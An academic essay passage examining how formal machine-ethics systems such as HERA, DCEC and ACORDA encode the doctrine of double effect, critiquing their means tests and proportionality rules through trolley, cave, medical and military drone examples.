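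A bad intention may make an act impermissible without giving others a reason to stop it. McMahan imagines a commander who needs a pilot for a justified raid on a military facility next to a children's hospital. One pilot has good intentions but would probably miss. The other is highly skilled but would drop the bombs in order to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, although that pilot will act impermissibly, because we are mainly responsible for our own intentions. By the same reasoning, a safety monitor with control over the second car should let it hit the dog. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's proposed checking layer should therefore not veto every action that fails their conditions.

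In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) argues that Thomson's objection misunderstands how intention enters the doctrine. He reformulates the doctrine by distinguishing types of action from particular actions. One way to use such a distinction is to ask whether somebody *could* perform the action with a good intention. The second car's swerve is then permissible, because the first car performs the same action to spare the person. In HERA, we would permit an action if any allowed list of intentions satisfied the conditions. The drawback is that two pilots whose raids have the same effects would always get the same verdict, as the sceptics think they should.

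Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that an agent's intention matters to others because of how the agent treats the victim. On his revised account of the doctrine, the choices it condemns involve an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. As McMahan reports, Quinn holds that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against foreseen harm, and Kamm replies that the terror bomber's victims cannot point to any way his intention affects them.

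McMahan thinks Kamm's reply proves too much. Suppose an enemy is about to murder a man, and we may let it happen because we would break several bones stopping it. We still may not kill the man first to save his organs for other patients, though he would die at about the same time anyway. A difference in what the agent does can therefore matter even if it leaves the victim no worse off. Reibetanz (1998) argues separately that Quinn's explanation condemns actions the doctrine is meant to allow, because people can perform permissible actions for the same objectionable reasons.

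Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives a rationale for the doctrine from natural law theory. Whatever we choose, we neglect or damage some good that we could have promoted, as when someone declines dinner with friends to work. An absolute ban on damaging basic goods would therefore be impossible to obey if it covered side effects, but we can always avoid damaging them intentionally. Moschella also argues that what people choose, whether as an end or as a means, shapes their character in a way that accepting a side effect does not. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* likewise makes permissibility depend partly on how an action forms the agent's character. These arguments explain why a person might care about the distinction between intended harm and side effects, but they apply to a car only if it makes choices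 in the relevant sense, or at least keeps learning from what it does.

A weaker version of the doctrine avoids the worst of the sceptics' examples. It holds only that there is normally a stronger reason against an action if its bad effect is intended. We could represent this by replacing the veto in F3b with a penalty. The second car would then have a stronger reason than the first not to hit the dog, but the person's life would outweigh that reason. A sceptic would still ask why the car's liking for killing dogs should count against sparing the person at all.

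### Guiding, judging and predicting

How strong these objections are depends on what a formal model is for. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose to use theirs to build agents that comply with the doctrine, verify existing agents and simulate cases that psychologists have given to people. These uses roughly correspond to guiding an agent's choices, judging the agent and predicting human verdicts.

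If the model is meant to guide choices, all the objections apply. Thomson's and Scanlon's arguments count against F3b and HERA's second condition, which can rule out the best available action because of a fact about the agent. Foot's gas example and McIntyre's example of warning civilians are also relevant, because they concern whether an action is permissible. A means test is compatible with Scanlon's argument if it is treated as a rule about which benefits count, but it is still open to the objection in Thomson's footnote.

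When judging an agent, however, the sceptics also want to know what it intends. Thomson allows that one might read the doctrine as a claim about fault, which would not conflict with her view. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's appeal to criminal law, which requires malicious intent, fits this purpose best, since a court judges people for what they have already done. An inspector who tests cars before sale would be right to reject the second car. But a forced choice between a person and a dog is a poor test, because both cars do the same thing. A better test is to put a dog beside an empty road and see whether the car leaves its lane. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest checking every action an agent might take in a situation, but their version of DCEC cannot express a check over all situations.

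Even for this purpose, the distinction between means and side effects may matter less than it seems. As Scanlon reports, Jonathan Bennett doubted that it affects our assessment of people. If a doctor kills a patient out of malice, we think badly of the doctor because of the doctor's ultimate end. It is less clear that we should think worse of someone who accepts a death as a means to a good end than of someone who accepts it as a side effect of pursuing the same end. This supports keeping F3b in a test of character more than it supports keeping F4.

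A model that only predicts human verdicts does not depend on whether the doctrine is true. Thomson could accept that most people reason as the doctrine describes and still think they are mistaken. Such a model could still misdescribe how people reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments by Joshua Knobe indicate that people are more inclined to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it. Someone who turns a trolley onto a man to save a rare wildflower may seem to intend his death, while someone who does so to save five people seems only to foresee it. If the moral verdict comes first, a program that infers intentions and derives the verdict from them could predict people's answers correctly but get the order of their reasoning wrong.

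The predictions may not carry over to machines either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged a dilemma differently depending on whether a human or a robot faced it. They also argue for building the doctrine into autonomous systems because they expect these systems will have to settle dilemmas in human-like ways. But a sceptic can accept that the doctrine predicts people's verdicts without agreeing that a car should follow it.

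## Whether the harm itself is the means

Even if the sceptics are wrong and an agent's intentions do help to decide what it may do, double effect has an older problem, which also affects any version that tests only the order of causes. On the footbridge, the heavy man's body stops the trolley, and the five would be just as safe if he somehow survived the impact. Ian could therefore claim that he used the collision as a means and only foresaw the death, and if that excuse works, the doctrine permits the push.

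### The closeness problem

Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that in many acts the doctrine traditionally prohibits, the agent only seems to intend a harm directly. On closer examination, the agent directly intends something neutral, and the harm is a foreseen effect closely connected to it.

In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) explain Jonathan Bennett's problem about the terror bomber. The bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. If they came back to life the day after the surrender, his plan would still have worked.

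In an example from Foot, a fat man leading a party of cavers gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while flood water rises behind him. The others will drown unless they blast him out with a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is outside, so he would survive if they left him alone. Foot thought it would be ridiculous to let the cavers plead that they meant only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. But she thought defenders of double effect would struggle to say how close a harm must be to an agent's aim to count as part of it.

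The problem also affects one of the doctrine's traditional medical applications. Defenders have usually forbidden a doctor to crush a fetus's skull to save the mother, but allowed a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman with cancer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to see why the fetus's death would not be a side effect in both cases or a means in both, and there is no clear solution.

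Counting every close harm as intended would not help, because defenders of the doctrine sometimes need the distinction Ian wants to draw. They say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and merely foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved him onto it, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. Yet the soldier's body absorbs the blast the same way in both cases. A program that allows the jump and forbids the shove must therefore represent who acted as well as the causes of the harm.

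### Using a person

Quinn tried to avoid the question of closeness. His version of the doctrine counts against any choice in which the agent intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm itself. Quinn calls this *direct agency*. The agent deliberately involves the victims in something, their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. Ian deliberately involves the man in a collision, so his choice counts as direct agency whether or not he also intends the man's death. Quinn holds that direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency, not that it is always wrong.

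A program could apply a version of Quinn's rule by checking whether an effect on a person is a but-for cause of both the agent's goal and harm to that person. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, which extends HERA, already defines goals and but-for causes, but applies them to Kant's rule.

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition misclassifies some cases. In their example, Jack wants to be alone in the library with Mary so that he can ask her out, and he sends Sam away with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. This is direct agency under Quinn's definition, because Jack involved Sam in something for his own purposes and Sam died as a result. Fischer and colleagues think Jack's motives have the same structure as the strategic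 bomber's, because Jack has no use for Sam's death.

Jack's case has the same equations as the footbridge case. In both, one event (Sam's departure or the collision) leads separately to the agent's goal and to a death. If Fischer and colleagues are right about Jack, no rule that considers only these equations can classify both cases correctly. The cases do differ in that Ian needs the heavy man, whereas Jack would have been happier if Sam had never come to the library.

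Fischer and colleagues next question whether the distinction matters morally. Suppose a box containing a bomb is next to some valuable books in a library. In one case we ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry the box away, and it kills her. In another we carry the box to the far end of the room, where she is working, and leave it beside her, and it kills her there. Only the first is direct agency, but they find the two equally hard to justify. This is weaker evidence than the case of Jack, because both actions trade a life for some books, and when two actions are so plainly wrong it is hard to tell whether one needs slightly more justification.

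What counts as involving someone is also unclear. Quinn discusses an example he credits to David Lewis, in which enemy leaders see bombs explode over a distant city and conclude, an instant before the blast reaches anyone, that the city has been destroyed. Quinn replies that the bomber still involves the civilians, by making bombs explode over them. Fischer and colleagues then imagine that the plane's final approach creates an optical illusion that convinces the leaders, after which the bombs drop automatically. The bomber no longer needs to involve the civilians, but his raid seems no easier to justify.

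### Treating contact as the harm

Another solution is to apply the means test to a different harm. John Mikhail, a legal scholar who argues that people judge trolley cases by implicit rules, applies it to *battery*, the legal term for unpermitted bodily contact. On the footbridge, the battery comes before the rescue and is a means to it. In Bystander, the trolley also strikes a man without his permission, but this is a side effect of turning the trolley. Mikhail can therefore tell the cases apart without claiming that anyone's death is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call his treatment of the doctrine careful, but not formal enough to automate.

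Battery also covers the cave case, since the blast clears the entrance by striking the fat man's body. It doesn't cover Lewis's bomber. The leaders despair when they see the explosion, and the blast touches the civilians only afterwards, so the contact is a side effect.

### Footbridge with one variable and with two

Lindner and colleagues' paper on HERA contains no model of Footbridge, but its definitions allow several. Let $a$ mean that Ian pushes the man and $F$ that the five die, with $u(F)=-5$ and $u(\neg F)=5$. Pushing has zero utility in itself, and Ian intends only $\neg F$.

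We can represent what happens to the man with a single variable $K$, "the trolley strikes and kills him", or with separate variables $H$, "the trolley hits him", and $D$, "he dies". To apply HERA's fourth condition, we then check whether anything with negative utility is a but-for cause of the five's survival.

| Model | Equations | Harm | If we remove the harm but keep the push | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
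| One variable | $K:=a$<br>$F:=\neg K$ | $u(K)=-1$ | The five die | Impermissible |
| Two variables | $H:=a$<br>$D:=H$<br>$F:=\neg H$ | $u(D)=-1$ | The five live | Permissible |
| Two variables, with contact as a harm | $H:=a$<br>$D:=H$<br>$F:=\neg H$ | $u(H)=-1$<br>$u(D)=-1$ | The five die if we remove $H$ | Impermissible |

In the second model, if $D$ is set to false, the trolley hits the man but he lives. The trolley still stops, so his death is not a means. The other conditions also hold, with a total utility of 5 − 1 = 4, so HERA permits the push.

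A reasonable rule for choosing between the two models is that two events should have separate variables if one could happen without the other, because otherwise intervening on one of them makes no sense. This gives Foot part of the criterion she wanted. A person in small pieces cannot be alive, so the cavers' excuse fails. But people sometimes survive being hit by heavy vehicles, so the rule favours separate variables in the footbridge case, and these give the wrong verdict.

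Dennis and Fisher favour the same kind of split as the repair for their smart home. It removes a silly prohibition there, but it would also lift the doctrine's best-known prohibition, in the footbridge case.

The third model, Mikhail's solution, keeps the variables separate but gives the collision its own negative utility, which restores the ban on pushing. It doesn't change the verdict on Bystander. In that case $F:=\neg a$, so the five live whether or not the trolley hits the man on the side track, and the total is 5 − 2 = 3.

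Counting unpermitted contact as a harm can rule out actions that help the person touched. Suppose Ian shoves a stranger out of the trolley's path without time to ask. If unpermitted contact has a utility of −1, the shove is a bad means to a good end, and HERA forbids it however much the stranger gains. We could set the utility to zero because the stranger would surely agree, but then someone has to settle questions about consent before applying the means test.

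### Splitting the crash

In Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program, the event `crash` has the same role as the variable $K$. The program classifies the push as impermissible because this one event both kills the man and stops the trolley.

Berreby and colleagues do not try dividing it, but the change is small. We replace `crash` with two automatic events:

| Event | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
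| `collide` | The trolley and a group of people are on the same section | The trolley is no longer on that section, and the group is fatally injured |
| `die` | The group is fatally injured | The group is not alive |

A collision has priority over the trolley running on, as a crash did before. Being alive is still the only right, so a collision is now morally indifferent, while dying is undesirable. If the agent pushes the man onto `main(2)`, the solver can still derive that something prevents the deaths of the five:

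`prevents(collide(group3, main(2)), die(group1))`

As before, `group3` is the man from the bridge and `group1` is the five. The rule against harmful means applies only if the event on the left is undesirable, and the collision isn't. The man's death is undesirable, but it happens after the trolley has stopped and prevents nothing. The proportionality rule doesn't rule out pushing him either, since it forbids an action only when the harm outweighs the good. The program therefore has two answer sets, one in which the agent throws the switch and one in which he pushes the man.

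Sarmiento and colleagues are right to warn against writing a death directly into the effects of pulling a lever. But a programmer who takes this advice a little further will split the death from the events that lead to it, because a model that includes more of the physics has more harmless steps between an action and a death.

One possible repair to the program is to add a right to safety, which Berreby and colleagues mention as an example of what a rights-based theory might protect. If we add the fluent "the man is safe" to the list of rights and specify that a collision ends it, the collision becomes undesirable, and the program once again forbids the push. It still permits throwing the switch, because the collision on the side track prevents nothing. This is Mikhail's solution expressed in terms of events, and it fails on surgery in the same way that the HERA version fails on helpful shoves.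 An incision ends the patient's safety and leads to a cure, so the program will forbid the operation unless the programmer adds an exception for consent.

### Labels and queries

The split does not affect the older programs that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote for ACORDA, because by a fixed rule they label any killing as intentional if a human being stops the trolley.

The constraint on `i_kill` also rules out a push that kills nobody. Suppose the heavy man is wearing armour that would let him stop the trolley unhurt, and we change the program to record no deaths. The ending is now `end(save_men,i_kill(0))`, which records zero intentional killings. ACORDA still discards the push because the constraint rules out `i_kill` with any number, even though there is no bad effect to which the doctrine could apply.

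Pereira and Saptawijaya's later counterfactual programs avoid the labels, but the verdict depends on which event we treat as the harm. For Loop Track, they treat the collision as the harm. If we add the rule `man_dies <- man_hit` and treat the death as the harm instead, the death is a side effect, and double effect permits Ned to turn the trolley.

Bennett's challenge to the terror bomber does less damage here than one might expect. In the published program, the killings terrorise the enemy directly. We can insert the appearance of death as an intermediate step:

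- `enemy_terrorised <- civilians_seem_dead.`
- `civilians_seem_dead <- civilians_killed.`

If we block the killings, the civilians do not seem dead, the enemy is not terrorised and the war goes on. So the deaths are a means, even though the bomber would have been content with a convincing fake. In the footbridge case, by contrast, the death comes after the useful event.

Lewis's version does defeat the test. There the explosion both convinces the leaders and kills the civilians, so the program needs these rules instead:

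- `enemy_terrorised <- explosion_seen.`
- `explosion_seen <- town_bombed.`
- `civilians_killed <- town_bombed.`

Blocking the last rule does not affect the enemy's terror. The program has the same structure as the strategic bomber's, and the test permits the raid.

### Deleting the man

The deletion test in DCEC gives the right answer in the footbridge case however finely the modeller divides the event. The test removes every formula that mentions the victim, $P_3$, so the result is the same whether the modeller uses one fluent for the collision and the death or several.

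Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition becomes less intuitive when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. In their example, someone breaks a window with a bat. The test deletes the window along with the bat, so nothing is left to break.

They do not discuss what this means for medicine, where the same person usually suffers the side effects and gets the benefit. Suppose that a drug makes a patient, $P$, nauseous on Monday and cures her on Wednesday, and that the nausea plays no part in the cure. To test whether the nausea is a means, the program collects the names in $nauseous(P)$ and deletes every formula that contains $P$, including the one that says she takes the drug. Without that formula, the program can prove that the cure does not occur. The nausea therefore counts as a means to the cure, and F4 forbids the treatment.

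The result would be the same if the nausea came on Friday. The definition requires the good effect to hold later than the harm, but not to begin later, and the patient is still cured on Saturday. A vaccination that causes a sore arm or an operation that leaves a scar would fail in the same way. A but-for test handles all of these cases correctly. If we set the nausea to false and leave the drug alone, the patient still recovers.

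The deletion test can also be too permissive when the victim is an obstacle, as in Foot's cave, rather than someone the agent needs, as on the footbridge. Suppose the modeller represents the blocked entrance by a formula that puts the fat man in it. Deleting every formula that mentions him clears the entrance, so the others can walk out. His death then counts as a side effect, and the dynamite passes F4. If the modeller instead writes "the entrance is blocked" as a separate fact that doesn't name him, the entrance stays blocked after the deletion, and his death counts as a means.

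The test treats the crushed fetal skull the same way, because without the fetus the mother would not be in danger. It also treats Sam's death as a side effect of Jack's plan, as Fischer and colleagues would want. Someone who agrees with them about Jack but wants to forbid the dynamite could point out that Sam could have left the library alive, whereas the dynamite could not have removed the fat man from the cave without killing him. That answer appeals to closeness again, which the deletion test ignores.

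The 2017 paper presents the definition as a first attempt and offers no fix for cases where the harm and the benefit involve the same objects. A simple fix would be to delete only the names that occur in the harm but not in the benefit. In the drug case there are no such names, so the program deletes nothing, the patient recovers, and the nausea counts as a side effect. In the footbridge case, $P_3$ is not among the people saved, so the program still deletes him and forbids the push. In the window case, it would delete the bat and leave the glass.

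The same change would help where a patient's suffering is itself the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dentist who probes a patient's teeth and asks where it hurts. She uses the pain to find the tooth that needs treatment, so any but-for test that gives pain a negative value will forbid the probing, though hardly anyone objects to it. The amended deletion test would allow it because the patient who feels the pain also gets the cure, but it would also allow the dentist to carry on if the patient had told her to stop.

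## Weighing the good effect against the harm

Even when a death is only a side effect, the action must meet the proportionality condition, which Mangan describes as having a grave enough reason. Most formalisms test this by comparing the number of people saved with the number killed, but moralists and lawyers have usually required more than a favourable balance.

### Balance, necessity and care

The first requirement they add to balance is necessity, which means that no less harmful action would secure the same good. Aquinas's limit on violence in self-defence is one such requirement, and so is the duty, stated in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, to get the good effect without the bad one where possible.

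Taking care to reduce the harm also matters. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that it isn't enough for soldiers not to intend civilian deaths. They must also intend to reduce those deaths as far as they can, and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. In one of his examples, a First World War soldier shouted into a cellar before throwing in a bomb, and a woman answered. Had enemy troops been inside, the shout would have warned them.

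The law keeps these requirements separate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises international humanitarian law as requiring that an attack be proportionate and that the attackers take feasible precautions beforehand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes limits on the load that submissions place on human reviewers, applies a four-part legal test. A burdensome measure must have a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary (meaning that nothing less burdensome would work), and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits. A measure can pass either of the last two parts and fail the other. For example, a sixteen-hour wait might be the mildest limit that works and still be excessive for an applicant who needs to submit something complex.

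### Four rules

The four main formalisms each have their own rule for the balance:

- Pereira and Saptawijaya compare deaths across options. ACORDA drops watching if more people would die that way than by acting, and drops acting if at least as many would die.
- Berreby and colleagues compare one harm with one good at a time. An action is impermissible if some bad event that it causes involves more people than some good event that it causes, or than some bad event that it prevents.
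- Lindner and colleagues add up the utilities of everything the action causes in HERA, and require a total above zero.
- Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require a net utility above a positive threshold, which they set at 0.5 in their tests.

The first rule is used to choose among actions that have already been found to comply with the ban on intentional killing, whereas the other three help to decide whether an action is permissible at all.

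The verbal definitions also differ, with Berreby and colleagues requiring a good effect "at least equivalent" to the bad one, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord requiring the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount. The latter's threshold of 0.5 doesn't ensure a significant margin when each life counts as 1, because saving even one more life than is lost exceeds it. Raising the threshold to 1 would forbid their own switch case, in which one person dies and two live.

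### Deaths that do not happen

The DCEC rule needs an extra assumption to permit that switch. Its formula, F2, sums utilities over every moment up to the horizon *H*, but only for fluents that the action starts or ends. Only deaths have a nonzero utility. If we count $P_3$'s death as something the action starts, every term in the sum is −1. If we count only the direct effect, the trolley changing tracks, the sum is 0. Neither sum exceeds 0.5, so throwing the switch fails F2.

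$P_1$ and $P_2$ do not appear in the sum, because they are alive throughout. To count their survival, we have to compare what happens with what would have happened without the action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably did this, since they simulated each case with and without the action and say that the simulation helps compute F2.

We can do the same with a horizon of 10. The trolley would reach $P_1$ at time 4 and $P_2$ at time 5. If the agent turns it at time 3, it reaches $P_3$ at time 6.

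| Person | Utility if the agent does nothing | Utility if the agent throws the switch |
|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | −7 (dead from 4 to 10) | 0 |
| $P_2$ | −6 (dead from 5 to 10) | 0 |
| $P_3$ | 0 | −5 (dead from 6 to 10) |
| Total | −13 | −5 |

The difference is 8, so the switch passes. But this way of counting makes the verdict depend on who dies first. If we remove $P_2$, the agent trades one life for another, and the difference is 7 − 5 = 2. The switch still passes, but only because $P_3$ dies two moments later than $P_1$ would have. If $P_3$ stood two positions nearer, the difference would be zero and the same trade would fail.

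Summing over time makes sense for pain, which is worse the longer it lasts, but counting each death only once would be safer, and it gives 2 − 1 = 1 in the original case.

The horizon causes a related problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. That is true of their ban on intending a bad effect, which then covers more moments, but a longer horizon can make F2 either stricter or looser. If the victim dies at once and the people saved would have died much later, F2 forbids the action under a short horizon and permits it under a longer one.

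### Three trades

We can now put three cases through all four rules. For DCEC, we count prevented deaths and count every death once.

In the first case, throwing the switch saves one person and kills one. In the second, it saves five but causes two separate harms. The trolley hits three people on a side track, and the switch also releases a parked wagon that kills three people elsewhere. In the third, the agent can save the five with either of two switches, but the first kills one person and the second kills two others.

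| Case | Deaths across options (ACORDA) | Pairs of head counts (2015 program) | Sum above zero (HERA) | Net utility above 0.5 (DCEC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One killed, one saved | Watch | Permitted, as 1 is not more than 1 | Forbidden: 1 − 1 = 0 | Forbidden: 0 |
| Three and three killed, five saved | Watch if the program records six deaths, throw if it records three twice | Permitted, as 3 is not more than 5 | Forbidden: 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 | Forbidden: −1 |
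| Two switches, killing one or two, five saved | Either switch | Both permitted | Both permitted: 4 and 3 | Both permitted: 4 and 3 |

The rules explicitly differ on trading one life for another, and this is a real moral disagreement that the doctrine's wording does not settle. The phrase "at least equivalent" favours the 2015 program, but it is hard to see what grave reason an agent would have for exchanging one stranger's death for another's.

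In the second case, the pairwise rule wrongly permits an action that kills six people to save five, because it never adds the two groups of victims together. If the modeller enters all six as one group, the rule forbids the same action, since 6 is more than 5.

The rule can also err in the opposite direction. It permits throwing a switch that saves five people and kills two. But if a sixth person is on the main track beside the five and is entered as a separate group, the rule forbids the same action, even though it now saves six people. This is because the two deaths outnumber the one death prevented in her group.

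ACORDA's result in the second case has a different cause. Its answers are sets of facts, and a set can't contain the same fact twice. If one rule derives `kill(3)` for the side track and another derives `kill(3)` for the wagon, the program records only three deaths. The printed Bystander program has the same limitation, so with two men on the side track it would still derive only `kill(1)`. The programmer has to add up the deaths and write the total into the rules.

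HERA and DCEC agree on every line, but they would give different verdicts on an agent who acts for a trivial reason. Suppose Hank throws the switch only to save his hat, which is lying on the track near the five. Let each life be worth 10 and the hat 1. HERA requires only one good effect to be intended and then counts them all, so it permits the action with a total of 1 + 50 − 10 = 41. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's rider to F3a counts only the intended benefit, so their version forbids the action with a total of 1 − 10 = −9. Their rule is closer to Mangan's wording, which concerns the agent's reason. HERA's rule is better for the five because it lets Hank throw the switch even if he doesn't intend to save them.

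The later version of HERA for plans adds up the values of all the facts in the final state. If the model includes ten people on a distant line who were never in danger, each worth 1 while alive, a plan that kills six people to save five has a total of 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 and passes. The original rule avoids this by counting only what the action causes.

### The needlessly lethal switch

None of the four rules forbids using the second switch in the third case, though nobody could justify using it when the first is available. Three of the rules test each action by itself. ACORDA compares options, but its printed preference only compares acting with watching, so it ranks both switches above watching and does not eliminate either in favor of the other.

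The repair in ACORDA takes one line. In a shorter notation that Pereira and Saptawijaya introduced for preferences, we can add:

`elim([end(save_men,ni_kill(K))]) <- exists([end(save_men,ni_kill(J))]), J < K.`

This eliminates a future in which *K* people die as a side effect if another future saves the five with fewer such deaths.

HERA already has two other principles that compare options, though neither is a perfect substitute. Its Pareto principle rejects an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. The first switch kills someone the second would spare, so the principle permits both. It would reject the second switch only if that switch also killed the first switch's victim.

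HERA's utilitarian principle does forbid the second switch, because it permits only the options with the highest total. But a robot that had to satisfy both this principle and double effect could be left with no permissible option. Suppose it can save the five either by throwing a switch that kills two people or by pushing one man in front of the trolley. The utilitarian principle permits only the push, because it kills the fewest people, and double effect forbids the push. A test of necessity should therefore come after the other conditions and compare an action only with alternatives that pass them. ACORDA follows this order.

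*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares simulated rescue robots, some of which must obey a ban on entering hazardous areas. The "UD" agent, which obeyed the ban, rescued more victims than the Deontic agent, which also never broke it, and the Utilitarian agent, which broke it most often. This suggests that applying a ban first need not reduce the number of victims rescued. However, in the runs that penalized crossing hazards, each crossing also used up time, so the ban kept robots off routes that were often slower anyway.

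We can also account for necessity by changing what we compare the action with. Some definitions of harm discussed by Bellot and colleagues measure a decision against a baseline decision, and the calculation for DCEC used doing nothing as its baseline. If we use the first switch as the baseline instead, the second saves one life and kills two, so its net utility is −1 and it fails F2. But if two switches would each kill one person, each has a net utility of 0 when measured against the other. A rule requiring more than 0.5 in every comparison would forbid both, so when the baseline is another rescue, the action should only have to be no worse.

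Walzer's second intention is harder to add. We could list "shout a warning, then throw the switch" as a separate option, which the test of necessity would select whenever the warning saves the man. But a head count ignores any harm to the agent short of death, so Hank would have to give the warning even if he had to break both legs to do it. A sum of utilities would weigh his injuries against the man's death on the same scale, and he could skip the warning if the two were close in value. Walzer asks for something between these, and the modeller would have to decide how much risk the agent must accept. The program also can't take a precaution that nobody has listed, whereas Walzer's soldier is supposed to look for one.

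### A drone between civilians and a factory

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, criticise the 2015 program for reducing proportionality to the number of lives saved. They replace the count with a relation between facts, in which one fact is *proportional* to another if it is less important or about equally important. Two facts of about equal importance are therefore proportional to each other, while in other cases the relation holds in only one direction. In their example, striking someone who is trying to kill you is proportional, but trying to kill someone who has struck you is not.

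One test case is a military drone with orders to destroy a missile launcher that is programmed to attack an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher able to attack the factory. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which saves the drone and the factory, but the missile harms the civilians.

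Each option has several effects, so the program needs a way to get from single facts to sets of them. Bonnemains and colleagues try two:

- *EachForOne*: every bad effect must be proportional to at least one good effect.
- *OneForEach*: for every good effect, at least one bad effect must be proportional to it.

Harm to the civilians is assumed to be proportional to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone. Carrying on passes EachForOne because saving the factory is enough to justify the harm, which is the only bad effect. It fails OneForEach because that criterion also weighs the harm against saving the drone.

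Intercepting the missile passes both criteria, since losing the drone, the mission and the factory's safety are all proportional to protecting the civilians. But the drone's destruction is the means of protecting them, so the means test forbids it. Under EachForOne, double effect thus permits the drone to let the missile hit the civilians and forbids it to save them. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that the doctrine forbids self-sacrifice, and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. (A modeller who gave the drone's destruction no moral weight of its own would not have this problem.)

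OneForEach is a poor criterion because adding a benefit can make an action fail it. Carrying on would pass if saving the factory were the only good effect, but it fails when the drone's survival is also counted. Adding a harm can likewise make an action pass. In their version of Footbridge, Bonnemains and colleagues consider a second bad effect of the push, that the agent becomes a murderer, and assume that this is not proportional to saving the five. The push would fail OneForEach if this were its only bad effect, but it passes because it also causes the man's death, which is proportional to saving the five.

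The 2015 rule in effect requires every harm to be proportional to every good, so it can go wrong both when we add harms and when we add benefits. EachForOne behaves more sensibly in both situations, but like the pairwise rule, it lets any number of harms be justified by the same good effect. If three deaths are proportional to five rescues, it would permit an action that kills two separate groups of three people to save five.

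Bonnemains and colleagues say that proportionality depends on common sense and personal convictions, and that nobody can define it once and for all because it varies with the situation. They describe even the assumption that losing a drone is proportional to keeping people alive as a military concern. The sources of variation they list include the choice of aggregation criterion, the designer's selection of facts and the interpretation of sensor data. They claim that the formal approach shows where the subjective choices are. It does so in the drone case, where we can trace the disagreement about whether to carry on to the choice between two criteria. But it does not help anyone choose between them, and the facts in the model don't include the number of civilians near the shed.

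### Harms with no common scale

The drone dilemma also requires a way to compare people with factories. Bonnemains and colleagues' utilitarian framework sorts facts into *fields*, such as human lives and goods. If the fields can't be compared, the program returns "undetermined" for both options. If the modeller ranks human lives above goods, every fact about lives outranks every fact about goods, and the drone must protect the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking ignores magnitude and can lead to questionable conclusions. A slight injury would outweigh any number of destroyed factories, including one that makes medicines, unless the modeller also represents the people who depend on them.

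Their double effect framework compares the same facts differently. It treats harm to the civilians as close enough in importance to the factory's safety to be proportional to it, though the ranking of fields puts the civilians strictly first.

Military proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly limit how much harm the good effect can justify instead. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for the targeting decisions of language models, takes its threshold for acceptable civilian harm from the Non-combatant Casualty Value used in American military practice. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses a ratio *R*, the minimum military advantage required per unit of harm. It converts this ratio into a minimum score of $1-1/R$ for human ability to override the weapon, so a ratio of 4 requires a score of 0.75.

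A ratio captures the idea of a grave reason better than the fixed surplus in DCEC. Killing 100 people to save 101 passes F2, just as killing one to save two does. If we require three lives saved for each person killed, both fail, while killing one to save five passes. But a ratio still requires someone to measure advantage and harm in units that can be divided, which was already the difficulty with military advantage and civilian lives.

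A different approach is to have the machine work out the weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a weapon system that scores its options for proportionality and for *force protection*, the safety of its own side. The system would simulate many scenarios with different levels of each, derive the weights automatically and then decide whether to fire. This spares the modeller from choosing the weights, but simulated scenarios can't establish how much risk soldiers ought to bear for civilians. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) offers the more cautious view that weighing a detected threat against the risks of a countermeasure will usually involve some human control.

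Written principles for AI systems sometimes give no guidance on how to weigh the good effect against the harm. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent". The constitution has an article on double effect, under which harm used as a means is impermissible and harm that is a foreseen side effect is "potentially permissible". An agent guided only by this wording could rule out pushing the man from the footbridge, but it could not tell whether Hank may throw a switch that kills six people to save five.

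## Omissions and allowing harm

Hank can always leave the switch alone. Five people then die, but most of us would say that he let them die, not that he killed them. This distinction between *doing* and *allowing* harm is easy to confuse with the distinction between intending and foreseeing it. The cases discussed so far include all four combinations:

| | The agent intends the harm | The agent only foresees the harm |
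|---|---|---|
| Doing | Ian pushes the man to stop the trolley | Hank throws the switch and the man on the side track dies |
| Allowing | The staff withhold a drug so that they can use the patient's organs | The staff give the drug to five other patients instead |

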